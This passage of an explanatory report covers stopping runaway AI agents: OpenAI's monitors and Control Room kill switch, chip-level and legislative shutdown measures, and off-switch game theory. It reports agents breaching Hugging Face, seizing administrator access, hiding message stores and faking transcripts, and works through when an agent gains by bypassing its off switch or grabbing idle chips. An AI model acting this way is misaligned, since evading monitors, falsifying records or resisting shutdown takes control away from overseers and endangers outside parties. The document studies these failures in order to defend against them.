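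The investigators rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Forlini notes that research by Anthropic and others found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of a model learning to hide its intentions in its written reasoning. The classifiers provide some protection because they don't depend on what the model writes.

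An agent may also falsify the record of its actions. METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although always on a small scale. A monitor should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent can't edit, kept by the systems the agent used.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but by then the company knew what to look for, and it had tuned the monitors used in its investigation to find this kind of behaviour. If it tuned the regular monitor the same way, the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would detect something new. Staff might also not stop the job after being paged.

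In the September incident, a good alert was followed by a slow response. According to CIOL, OpenAI's monitor raised the alarm about 12 minutes after the model in training contacted the chatbot, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. Business Standard reports that when the run didn't stop automatically, staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves, which helps explain the two-and-a-half-hour delay. If the alert was among the most serious, the August procedure had given them 30 minutes.

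### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for cutting off a research job's access to AI models. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* links Control Room to the September failure. OpenAI calls a researcher's code the workload. This code runs separately from the inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs. Control Room works through the inference engine, so it can cut off access without relying on the workload.

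ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The workload registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an identifier.
2. The workload sends this identifier with every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If it does, the engine runs the model and returns the output.
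5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark the identifier as stopped.
6. When the engine next asks for permission, Control Room refuses and the engine rejects the request.

The same identifier covers every model that the job uses. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because its many research teams write and change their own workloads, but nearly all of that code reaches the models through a few routes. Even if a team made a mistake in its own shutdown code, its job would still lose access to the models.

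A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take full effect. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, The Indian Express reports. The cache temporarily stores recent permissions so that Control Room doesn't have to answer every request afresh. If a job made 100 requests a second and the cache kept its permission for 35 seconds, Control Room would answer once instead of 3,500 times. But the engine could keep using the old permission for up to 35 seconds after Control Room had revoked it. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

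At 50 tokens a second, an agent could write 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, and 700 agents could write over 1.2 million. Checking permission only before each request also isn't enough if an answer already in progress takes ten minutes to generate, so the engine must either cut long answers short or check again as it writes them.

Control Room is fail-closed, so if it breaks down or somebody disables it, the engines reject requests until it works again. One fault could therefore halt all the research that depends on it. OpenAI's customer products run on separate systems with their own ways to take a model offline, so Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT and shouldn't interrupt it.

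When OpenAI announced Control Room, the fail-closed rule already applied to research with its most capable models, and the company expected to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also runs automated checks for inference engines that skip the permission step. These are necessary because an agent with its own copy of a model and an unapproved engine could run the model without permission. The July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so Control Room should also run on machines that research jobs can't reach.

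The workload's code keeps running after a stop, and so might any program that an agent has launched elsewhere. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff had to shut down six groups of programs that agents had created, remove 22 administrator accounts, and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Control Room would have stopped the agents from adding to these, but staff would still have had to find and remove the existing ones.

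Stopping jobs by identifier is also harder when many go wrong together. The 700 attacking agents came from more than one batch of runs, so somebody would have had to work out which identifiers to stop. OpenAI was already developing tools in August to halt evaluations by type of job, agent or task. A stopped workload also shouldn't be able to register again under a new identifier. The operator could prevent this by suspending the workload's safety case along with the job.

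OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, how often it has used the system to stop a run, or how many of those stops were false alarms. CIOL adds that the company hasn't shown that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier incidents. It probably wouldn't have helped in June, when staff chose to let the run continue. It might have helped a great deal in September if the monitor had signaled it to stop the run.

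### An hour and 35 seconds

The time for which a runaway job can continue is:

exposure = time to surface + time to alert + time to decide + time to stop

The first term is the time before the monitoring system identifies the behaviour as a concern. OpenAI has set no target for it. The other three have a target or a limit:

| Stage | Longest time within the target or limit | Share of the total |
|---|---:|---:|
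| Alert staff | 30 minutes | 49.5% |
| Decide whether the alarm is false | 30 minutes | 49.5% |
| Stop the job | 35 seconds | 1% |

If OpenAI only just meets both targets, the job runs for another 60 minutes and 35 seconds after the monitor first reports the problem. At 50 tokens a second, an agent could write about 182,000 tokens in that time, only 1,750 of them during the 35 seconds Control Room needs to take effect. Cutting the decision from 30 minutes to 15 would save almost 26 times as much time as making the switch instantaneous.

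The real times may be much shorter, since both 30-minute figures are upper targets. They could also be much longer if the monitor misses the first signs. If detection took 12 hours, the 35 seconds would be less than 0.1% of the total.

In September, the run continued for about 165 minutes after the model contacted the chatbot. If the monitor had sent a stop instruction to Control Room when it raised the alarm, the run would have lost its access to the model within 13 minutes. Nearly all of the time saved would have come from not waiting for a human decision, though the decision would have had little effect without a reliable switch.

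An hour can still be too long. The July agents exchanged an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour, and they broke into another company's systems in only days. Even 35 seconds is too long to prevent a single destructive command.

### Who decides to stop a job

Whether to stop jobs automatically depends on how often the alarm is right. In the earlier example, a detector flagged nine dangerous jobs and about 50 harmless ones. Suppose each job uses 512 chips, and an automatic pause leaves them idle for the 30 minutes staff need to investigate. Each pause uses 256 chip-hours, worth about $1,040 at the April price for Blackwell chips. The 50 false alarms cost about $52,000, or $5,800 for each dangerous job the detector catches. Automatic pausing is worthwhile if a dangerous job would do more than $5,800 of damage in half an hour.

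A less accurate detector changes the answer. If only one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, the operator has to pause 999 harmless jobs to catch one dangerous one, at a cost of about $1 million. A breach of another company's systems could easily do more than $5,800 of damage in half an hour, but few jobs are likely to do $1 million of damage that quickly. Because the figures on false alarms are missing, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its monitor is accurate enough to control the switch directly.

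OpenAI has published a little evidence about its monitor for long agent sessions. It replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity. But a test on known misbehaviour can't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

Staff who have cleared 50 false alarms in a month may clear the next one without looking closely. Researchers whose runs keep stopping will press for a less sensitive monitor or look for ways to work outside it. An agent or an outside attacker could also trigger alarms to halt a rival's job.

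Even so, for most research jobs it seems right to pause the job automatically and let a person decide whether to restart it. A false alarm then wastes some chip-hours, fewer if the operator reviews alarms quickly, whereas letting a runaway job continue for half an hour might harm people outside the company. OpenAI intends to move in this direction and eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown when problems are severe. Stopping a system that a hospital relies on can itself injure someone, so the software there might block only the agent's riskiest actions and leave the decision about a full stop to a person. Someone would need to be on duty at all times to make that decision.

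Stopping a job should require less authority than restarting it. The monitor, any on-call responder and the researcher who runs the job should all be able to pause it without permission, because waiting for a senior manager could add hours. Somebody who doesn't work on the job should help decide whether to restart it, since its researchers have deadlines and may be too ready to believe that the problem is fixed. The monitor shouldn't be able to restart jobs, because an agent that found a way to mislead the monitor might then be able to restart itself.

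The people making the decision also need to know what their colleagues have seen. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders took a compromised service offline, and two days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. One of its teams had known about the agents' messages since May, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about them. Giving those leaders more power to stop jobs would have achieved little without that information. In its plan of action, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a job or approve restarting it.

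Anyone with the power to stop workloads can abuse it, for instance by halting the work of a team that competes with their own for chips. The company should record every stop and who ordered it, and have someone independent review the false alarms. But it shouldn't punish responders for honest mistakes. At OpenAI in June, the person on call would have had to interrupt an important evaluation because of one ambiguous alert, and someone who expected to be blamed for a false alarm would have had a strong reason to let the evaluation run.

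## Enforcement by cloud providers, chipmakers and governments

A company's own switch works only if the company uses it in time. Managers may not want to stop a job that earns money or is close to a deadline, or they may act too late, as OpenAI did in July after missing several warnings. An attacker or an agent may also get control of the switch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it had no control over the chips that ran the agents.

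A cloud provider can cut off a customer's machines, a chipmaker could design chips that stop working unless their permission to run is regularly renewed, and a government could order an AI company to shut a system down. All three know less about a particular job than the company running it, so they are likely to notice trouble later and to stop more than they need to.

### Why compute is easier to control than code

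Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that only a few companies can make. The paper lists four useful properties:

- Compute is detectable, because large AI projects need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity.
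- It is excludable, because the owner of a chip can keep other people from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three companies that dominated advanced chipmaking in 2023: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Governments could use these properties in three ways. The first is visibility, for instance by requiring cloud providers to report large training runs. The second is allocation, such as subsidising compute for public-interest work or slowing AI progress as a whole. The third is enforcement, or stopping people who break the rules. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which measures would be desirable. They warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend excluding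 small-scale computing from the controls.

The four properties fit a large training run much better than a single agent. A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but an agent whose model fits on eight chips could run in an office, and its electricity use would not show what it was doing. Controls on compute might prevent a company from training a dangerous model, or switch off thousands of agents together, but they won't identify the one agent in a thousand that is misbehaving.

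Fixed limits also become outdated quickly. Ansari estimates that training compute for leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a limit that covers only the largest training run today would, in two years, cover runs one-sixteenth the size of the largest. Developers can also stay below a limit by training a small model on a larger one's output, or by letting a model use more compute when it answers.

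### From the cloud account to the chip

Cloud providers are the outside parties closest to most jobs. For billing, they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. They can also suspend customers who break their terms, and often do. Ansari, who rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms from published research, considers account suspension deployable today. Software can also use a provider's records to recognise AI training, with 95% accuracy in one study of ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested this method on customers who disguise their work, and it can't tell whether the model being trained is dangerous.

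A customer can also divide a job between providers. If each provider must report anyone who uses 10 million chip-hours, a customer could buy 4 million from each of three without being reported. To prevent this, providers would have to verify customers' identities and share each customer's total usage. Suspending accounts also wouldn't stop a company such as Google, which runs jobs in its own data centres.

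Licensing would work on any chip that had it built in, whoever owned the data centre. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads thousands of small circuits across a chip, each controlling something the chip needs to function. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip calculates. To renew it, the circuit generates a random number, and an outside authority signs a licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature against a key built into the chip, then adds to the allowance. An old licence won't work because the random number is different each time. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuit shuts off its part of the chip, and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

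A milder scheme would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. A fleet of 100,000 slowed chips would still have the capacity of 1,000 ordinary ones, which is too little for the largest training runs but enough to run many agents.

The size of the allowance also affects how quickly a chip stops. If each licence covers a week of full-speed work, a chip can run for up to a week after the authority refuses to renew it. If it covers an hour, the chip stops much sooner, but an hour's failure at the licensing service would stop every busy chip that depends on it. Even an hour is much longer than the 35 seconds that OpenAI's Control Room needs. Licences are therefore more useful against a company that refuses to stop than in a sudden emergency.

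Another proposal would limit how fast chips can exchange data outside an approved group, so that nobody could combine enough of them to train a leading model. One version sets the limit at 1 gigabyte a second. Suppose two groups of chips have to exchange 20 gigabytes, which takes 20 seconds at that speed. They would spend 91% of their time waiting if they exchanged data after every two-second training step, but only about 2% if they did so every 500 steps. Researchers are getting better at training with infrequent exchanges, and Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. The limit would also do little to restrict an agent, which may need only a few chips in one group.

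An authority could also use licences to slow or disable chips remotely, for example after somebody smuggles them abroad. A server in a known place can check a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to respond to a message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Disabling chips is more contentious than locating them, because a government that controlled the licences could switch off another country's computers. The memory throttles designed at Princeton might allow a gentler response,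 but they too exist only in simulation.

| Measure | Readiness, according to Ansari | Effect on a runaway agent |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud account | Deployable now | Stops it if it runs on that provider's machines |
| Licences that chips must renew | Needs research and development | Stops it when the chip's allowance runs out |
| Limits on linking chips | Speculative if built into chips; limits on the size of a cluster are nearer | Very little |
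| Remote slowing or disabling | Needs research and development; politically speculative | Slows or stops everything on the chip |

The chip-level measures are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. A project that began in 2026 would take effect between about 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and some could sell chips without the controls.

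### An international pause button

In 2025, Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Global Compute Pause Button" to let governments halt dangerous training runs anywhere. As Ansari describes it, chips would have licences that work offline and tamper-proof caps that stop them after a set number of operations. A registry would track each chip, and chip factories would follow production rules modelled on those for medicines.

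The caps would depend on the registry. If a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip is capped at 10²⁰, the run would stop a tenth of the way through on 100,000 chips but finish on a million. The authority therefore has to know how many chips each developer has, and inspectors have to look for unregistered chips. Ansari rates inspections of data centres as deployable today, though inspectors can't be everywhere all the time.

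A simple cap also counts every operation equally, so it could stop a hospital's software as easily as a dangerous training run. To exempt the hospital, the chip would have to prove what it had been doing without revealing private data. Some Nvidia chips have hardware that could help with this, but in the versions Ansari reviews, that hardware doesn't yet work for jobs spread across many chips.

The participating governments would also have to agree on who controls the shutdown mechanism. With five governments, requiring all of them to sign every licence would let any one stop the other four's chips, and requiring all of them to approve a shutdown would let any one block it. A majority vote reduces both problems, but the governments still need a rule for when a member doesn't answer. Ansari lists this as an open question for shared control of training runs and says no prototype exists. For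 now, a coalition of governments could start with the registry and inspections, which would help it find large clusters even if it couldn't switch them off.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A national law can take effect sooner because it can place duties on companies without waiting for new chips. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced such a bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as H.R. 9917. The bill would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company operating the system offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

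Because the first threshold is in dollars, a change in chip prices could push a system over it. For example, 30 million hours on Blackwell chips would cost $82.5 million at the February price of $2.75 an hour, but $122 million at the April price of $4.08. The bill lets the Department of Homeland Security determine the price but doesn't specify whether to use the price at the time of training.

The second threshold has a larger gap. A model released in July earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so read literally, the bill can't cover it before January. Regulators might avoid this by treating all versions of a product as one system. The bill also requires the department to update its definitions within 90 days of enactment, and the department could close the gap then.

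Within the same 90 days, the department would have to require companies to maintain the ability to stop a system's inference, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) adds throttling to this list, but the bill only requires the department to consider mandating it. The bill suggests throttling as one of a series of graduated responses, which also includes disabling one of the system's capabilities or moving users to an earlier version.

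The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. A covered incident is one in which a system interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides its actions from a monitor, pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, or unintentionally causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. The department would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Its order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and records, notify users, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance, for example with an inspection.

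A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it would have good reason to comply. A company that earned $40 billion a year would make about $110 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay the fine while it argued its case. The government could then ask a court to make it comply.

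A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is lenient for an emergency switch, because a company whose switch failed when needed might escape a penalty by repairing it a month later. The bill also doesn't require regular tests, though the department's rules could.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January.

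### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face incident?

The posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced its breach, as Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. This makes it doubtful that the breach prompted the bill, although Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) calls the bill a direct response to recent incidents in which AI models exceeded their limits. The breach may still have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill, and it certainly helped them explain it.

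It is also doubtful that the bill would have applied. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in an evaluation. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents left it, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running.

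The bill's definition wouldn't cover the experimental model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had never offered it to customers and it had no revenue. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, might qualify if regulators counted earlier versions with it. But an order that stopped only Sol would have left the experimental model running.

Even if the bill had covered both models, the government would probably have acted too late. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach around 20 July, so its report would have been due around 4 August, two weeks after it announced the incident. By then, it had stopped the evaluation and shut down the last known version of the experimental model. An order issued right after the announcement might have stopped that version a few days sooner, but the attack had ended by 13 July.

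Congress could fix much of this by covering internal use and ending the testing exclusion when a system acts outside its test environment. The exclusion is useful because companies test whether models will resist a shutdown, and they might run fewer of these tests if each bad result could lead to a government order.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced another bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. (The posted text has "10✖26", presumably a typing error, since almost any program performs more than 260 operations.)

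The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, but would have to find an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
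| When | After an incident | When a catastrophe is an imminent risk |
| What it reaches | Systems that companies offer to others | Development, release and internal use |
| How long it lasts | No stated limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest daily fine for disobeying | $20 million | $10 million, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

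A 45-day order could rest on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem first, but could skip this if there wasn't time. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. But courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. A company might therefore lose several weeks of work and never have a court decide whether the order was justified.

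The FRONTIER Act fits the Hugging Face incident better in some respects. It would cover the experimental model if it exceeded the compute threshold, and OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. But the agents' known actions caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so the Secretary would have had to show that something much worse was likely.

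The bill's requirement for outside assessments might have helped more. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety practices, including how they monitor internal use, at least every six months. An assessor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests that went wrong.

The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could authorise such restrictions only if they expressly referred to that procedure, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both as written, a company could argue that a shutdown order from Homeland Security was unenforceable.

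Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used an export law to temporarily hold back the public release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A single procedure, set out in a law written for AI, could give companies clearer rights than an export law stretched to cover it.

In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to let states keep stricter laws, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

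### Objections to a government switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are unlikely to stop a cyberattack quickly with these powers and more likely to misuse them. He is probably right about speed, because Homeland Security would have to learn of an incident, investigate it and consult two other officials before acting. But the bill also requires companies to have their own working switch, which could save time even if the government never issued an order.

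The risk of misuse is a stronger objection. The Kill Switch Act counts any pursuit of an unintended goal outside testing as a loss of control. AI systems often misunderstand what people want, so an administration that disliked a company could use a minor failure as grounds for an order. The Act requires orders to be proportionate and the department to report each one to Congress, and the company can go to court. These safeguards would be stronger if every order expired unless the government justified it again, as in the FRONTIER Act.

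Thierer also worries about "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and then stop. This is a prediction, and the bill would let companies do more than the minimum. Lieu replies that companies currently have no legal duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism, according to Nairametrics, which cites the BBC. OpenAI built Control Room without such a law, which suggests that some companies will act voluntarily, but it announced the tool only after its agents had attacked another company. The Icelandic news site Vísir, in *Vilja tryggja að hægt sé að óvirkja gervigreindina*, lists ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the groups that support the bill.

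A central switch can also become a single point of failure. This is a serious objection to chip licences because anyone who stole the signing keys could license forbidden work, and anyone who disabled the licensing service could stop useful work. Several authorities could share control, but they would then take longer to agree on a renewal. The objection is weaker against the two bills because the government would send an order for the company's staff to carry out, rather than operate a switch itself. The company would still need to protect its own switch from attackers.

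Strict rules could also drive work abroad. Ansari notes that customers refused by one cloud provider can move to a country with weaker rules. The Kill Switch Act places its duties on the company rather than the data centre, so an American company probably couldn't escape them by renting machines overseas. Its customers could still switch to a foreign developer that the US government can't easily punish. Export rules give the government some leverage over such developers. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

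A developer that publishes a model's parameters can shut down its own service, but other people's copies will keep running. The Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider how companies release parameters when it decides which systems to cover, but it doesn't specify how a company could stop copies it no longer controls. To stop those copies, the government would have to go to whoever operates the chips running them.

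## Agents with open-ended goals

The research agent on the invented cluster always has another experiment to run, and most scheduling theory doesn't cover jobs that never run out of work. The operator has a worse problem if the agent also has a reason to get around its limits.

### Where scheduling theory breaks down

Schedulers usually assume that every job ends. A shortest-remaining-time scheduler, which runs the job closest to finishing, can't place an open-ended agent because the agent has no end point. If the scheduler treats the agent's remaining time as infinite, the agent goes last whenever another job is waiting, and the scheduler can't rank two such agents against each other. If it instead uses the length of each experiment, the agent can stay ahead of longer jobs by submitting a stream of short experiments.

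Finish-time fairness is undefined too, because the agent has no finish time, so a scheduler like Themis can't measure how fairly the agent is treated.

Capacity planning relies on finite demand. Without the research agent, the cluster is 12 chips short during the day, and the operator could fix that by buying 12 more. With the agent, no purchase would clear the queue, because the agent could use even 10,000 more chips. It fills every idle chip and keeps utilisation near 100% at any cluster size, so high utilisation doesn't necessarily mean that the cluster is too small. The extra compute may be worth very little to the operator. If the first 50 experiments each day produce most of the useful findings, the operator can stop at 50, but it has to work out that limit itself because the agent will request more compute regardless.

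Strategy-proof rules don't restrain an open-ended agent, because it can truthfully ask for every chip. Auctions also fail, because their payment rules encourage honest bids only from bidders who value the money they keep. Suppose a place in the queue is worth $3 to the agent's principal, and the agent has $50 to spend and no use for any left over. It does best by bidding all $50. If the next-highest bid is $6, the principal pays $6 for something worth $3.

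Schedulers are designed for jobs that don't change their own allocation, such as ordinary training runs. An agent with the right permissions could raise its own priority, start jobs under another team's name or ask an engineer for a larger quota. It could also increase its allocation without misbehaving. A laboratory might well ask its research agent to improve the scheduler, and a change that speeds up the average job could also favour the agent's own jobs.

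### Why almost any goal might favour more chips

Those failures can occur with an agent that does exactly what its principal wants. A well-known argument holds that an agent with almost any goal also has a reason to acquire resources and avoid interruption. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces part of this argument to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation helps with most objectives, even for a machine that doesn't otherwise care whether it survives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means are useful for a wide range of ends, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

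The argument has five steps:

1. The agent has a goal, and chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For most goals, having more resources raises the chance of success and being stopped lowers it.
3. The agent therefore has a reason to acquire resources and keep running.
4. Nothing else that the agent cares about outweighs this reason.
5. The agent is able to act on it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the second step for shutdown. Suppose an agent can choose among four final states, one of which is shutdown, and stay in the one it picks. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the states, and shutdown has the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With 1,000 final states and 1,000 different rewards, it would do best by avoiding shutdown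 in 99.9% of the assignments.

The original theorem guaranteed only that at least half of such rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this minimum to three-quarters for a small environment much like the example.

The shutdown result covers agents that follow the best possible policy in a world with a finite number of states and value distant rewards as much as immediate ones. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem is also based on counting possible goals, not on evidence about which ones an agent will have. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones.

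In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to this kind of counting. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. The network now contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most goals favour entering it. If agents would enter, developers have an easy way to neutralise them. But if a sensible agent would recognise that the network amounts to shutdown, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

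The first step is also doubtful, because trained models don't necessarily maximise anything. Training may produce a collection of habits, including stopping when told to, with no single goal behind them. The second step has exceptions too. An agent whose only task is to back up a disk by 5 p.m. gains nothing from 500 extra chips. The step is most convincing for agents with open-ended goals, which can always use more computing power.

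Thorstad puts most weight on the fourth step. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give people tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for the right reasons. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent would do after hours of failed attempts at a task, though it counts against the idea that a model must take every instruction literally.

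Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity, which depends on a very strong version of the fourth step. A cluster operator has to worry about much smaller problems, such as an agent taking 200 idle chips without permission. That requires only a mild preference for getting more done and weak respect for the rules. The argument gives the operator a good reason to prepare for such behavior, but doesn't show how often it will happen.

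### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent would choose to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose an agent thinks that continuing its work is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Stopping is worth 0.

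| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---:|
| Continues without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to an overseer who is never wrong | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defers to an overseer who is wrong a fifth of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 | 3.2 |

Deferring is best because the overseer knows something that the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly. With these payoffs, deferring to a fallible overseer still beats stopping as long as the overseer is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

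A more confident agent has less to gain from asking. If it is certain that continuing is worth +10, it gets 10 by bypassing the switch and only 8 by deferring to the overseer, who is wrong a fifth of the time. With these payoffs, an agent that is more than about 89% sure does better by not asking.

An agent would sometimes be right to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an operator watching an agent bypass its switch can't easily tell whether the agent's confidence is justified or mistaken.

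They also derive a formula for the case where the agent's beliefs about the value of an action follow a normal distribution:

incentive to defer = σ²s − |μ|c

Here μ is the agent's average estimate of the value, and σ² is the variance, which measures the agent's uncertainty. The probability that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess is c, and s measures how quickly the overseer's probability of approving rises with the true value. The agent has more reason to defer when it is unsure and the overseer's decisions track what is actually good, and less reason when it already leans strongly one way and expects the overseer to overrule it arbitrarily.

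Developers can't solve the problem by making an agent unsure of everything, because an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value. The loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from.

An open-ended agent also keeps learning, which can reduce the uncertainty that makes it defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The original off-switch game has a single round, and the robot's only new information is the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch and learn more from them before deciding. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which studies games in which the players have private information, leaves repeated decisions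 to later work.

The game is also a poor model of routine preemption. When a scheduler takes an agent's chips because customers are busy, the interruption is not evidence about whether the agent's work is good. For an agent that cares only about its own task, it is no different from a power cut. Suppose continuing is worth 4 on average, being interrupted is worth 0, and the scheduler interrupts at random half the time. The agent expects to get 2 if it accepts the interruptions and 4 if it can prevent them.

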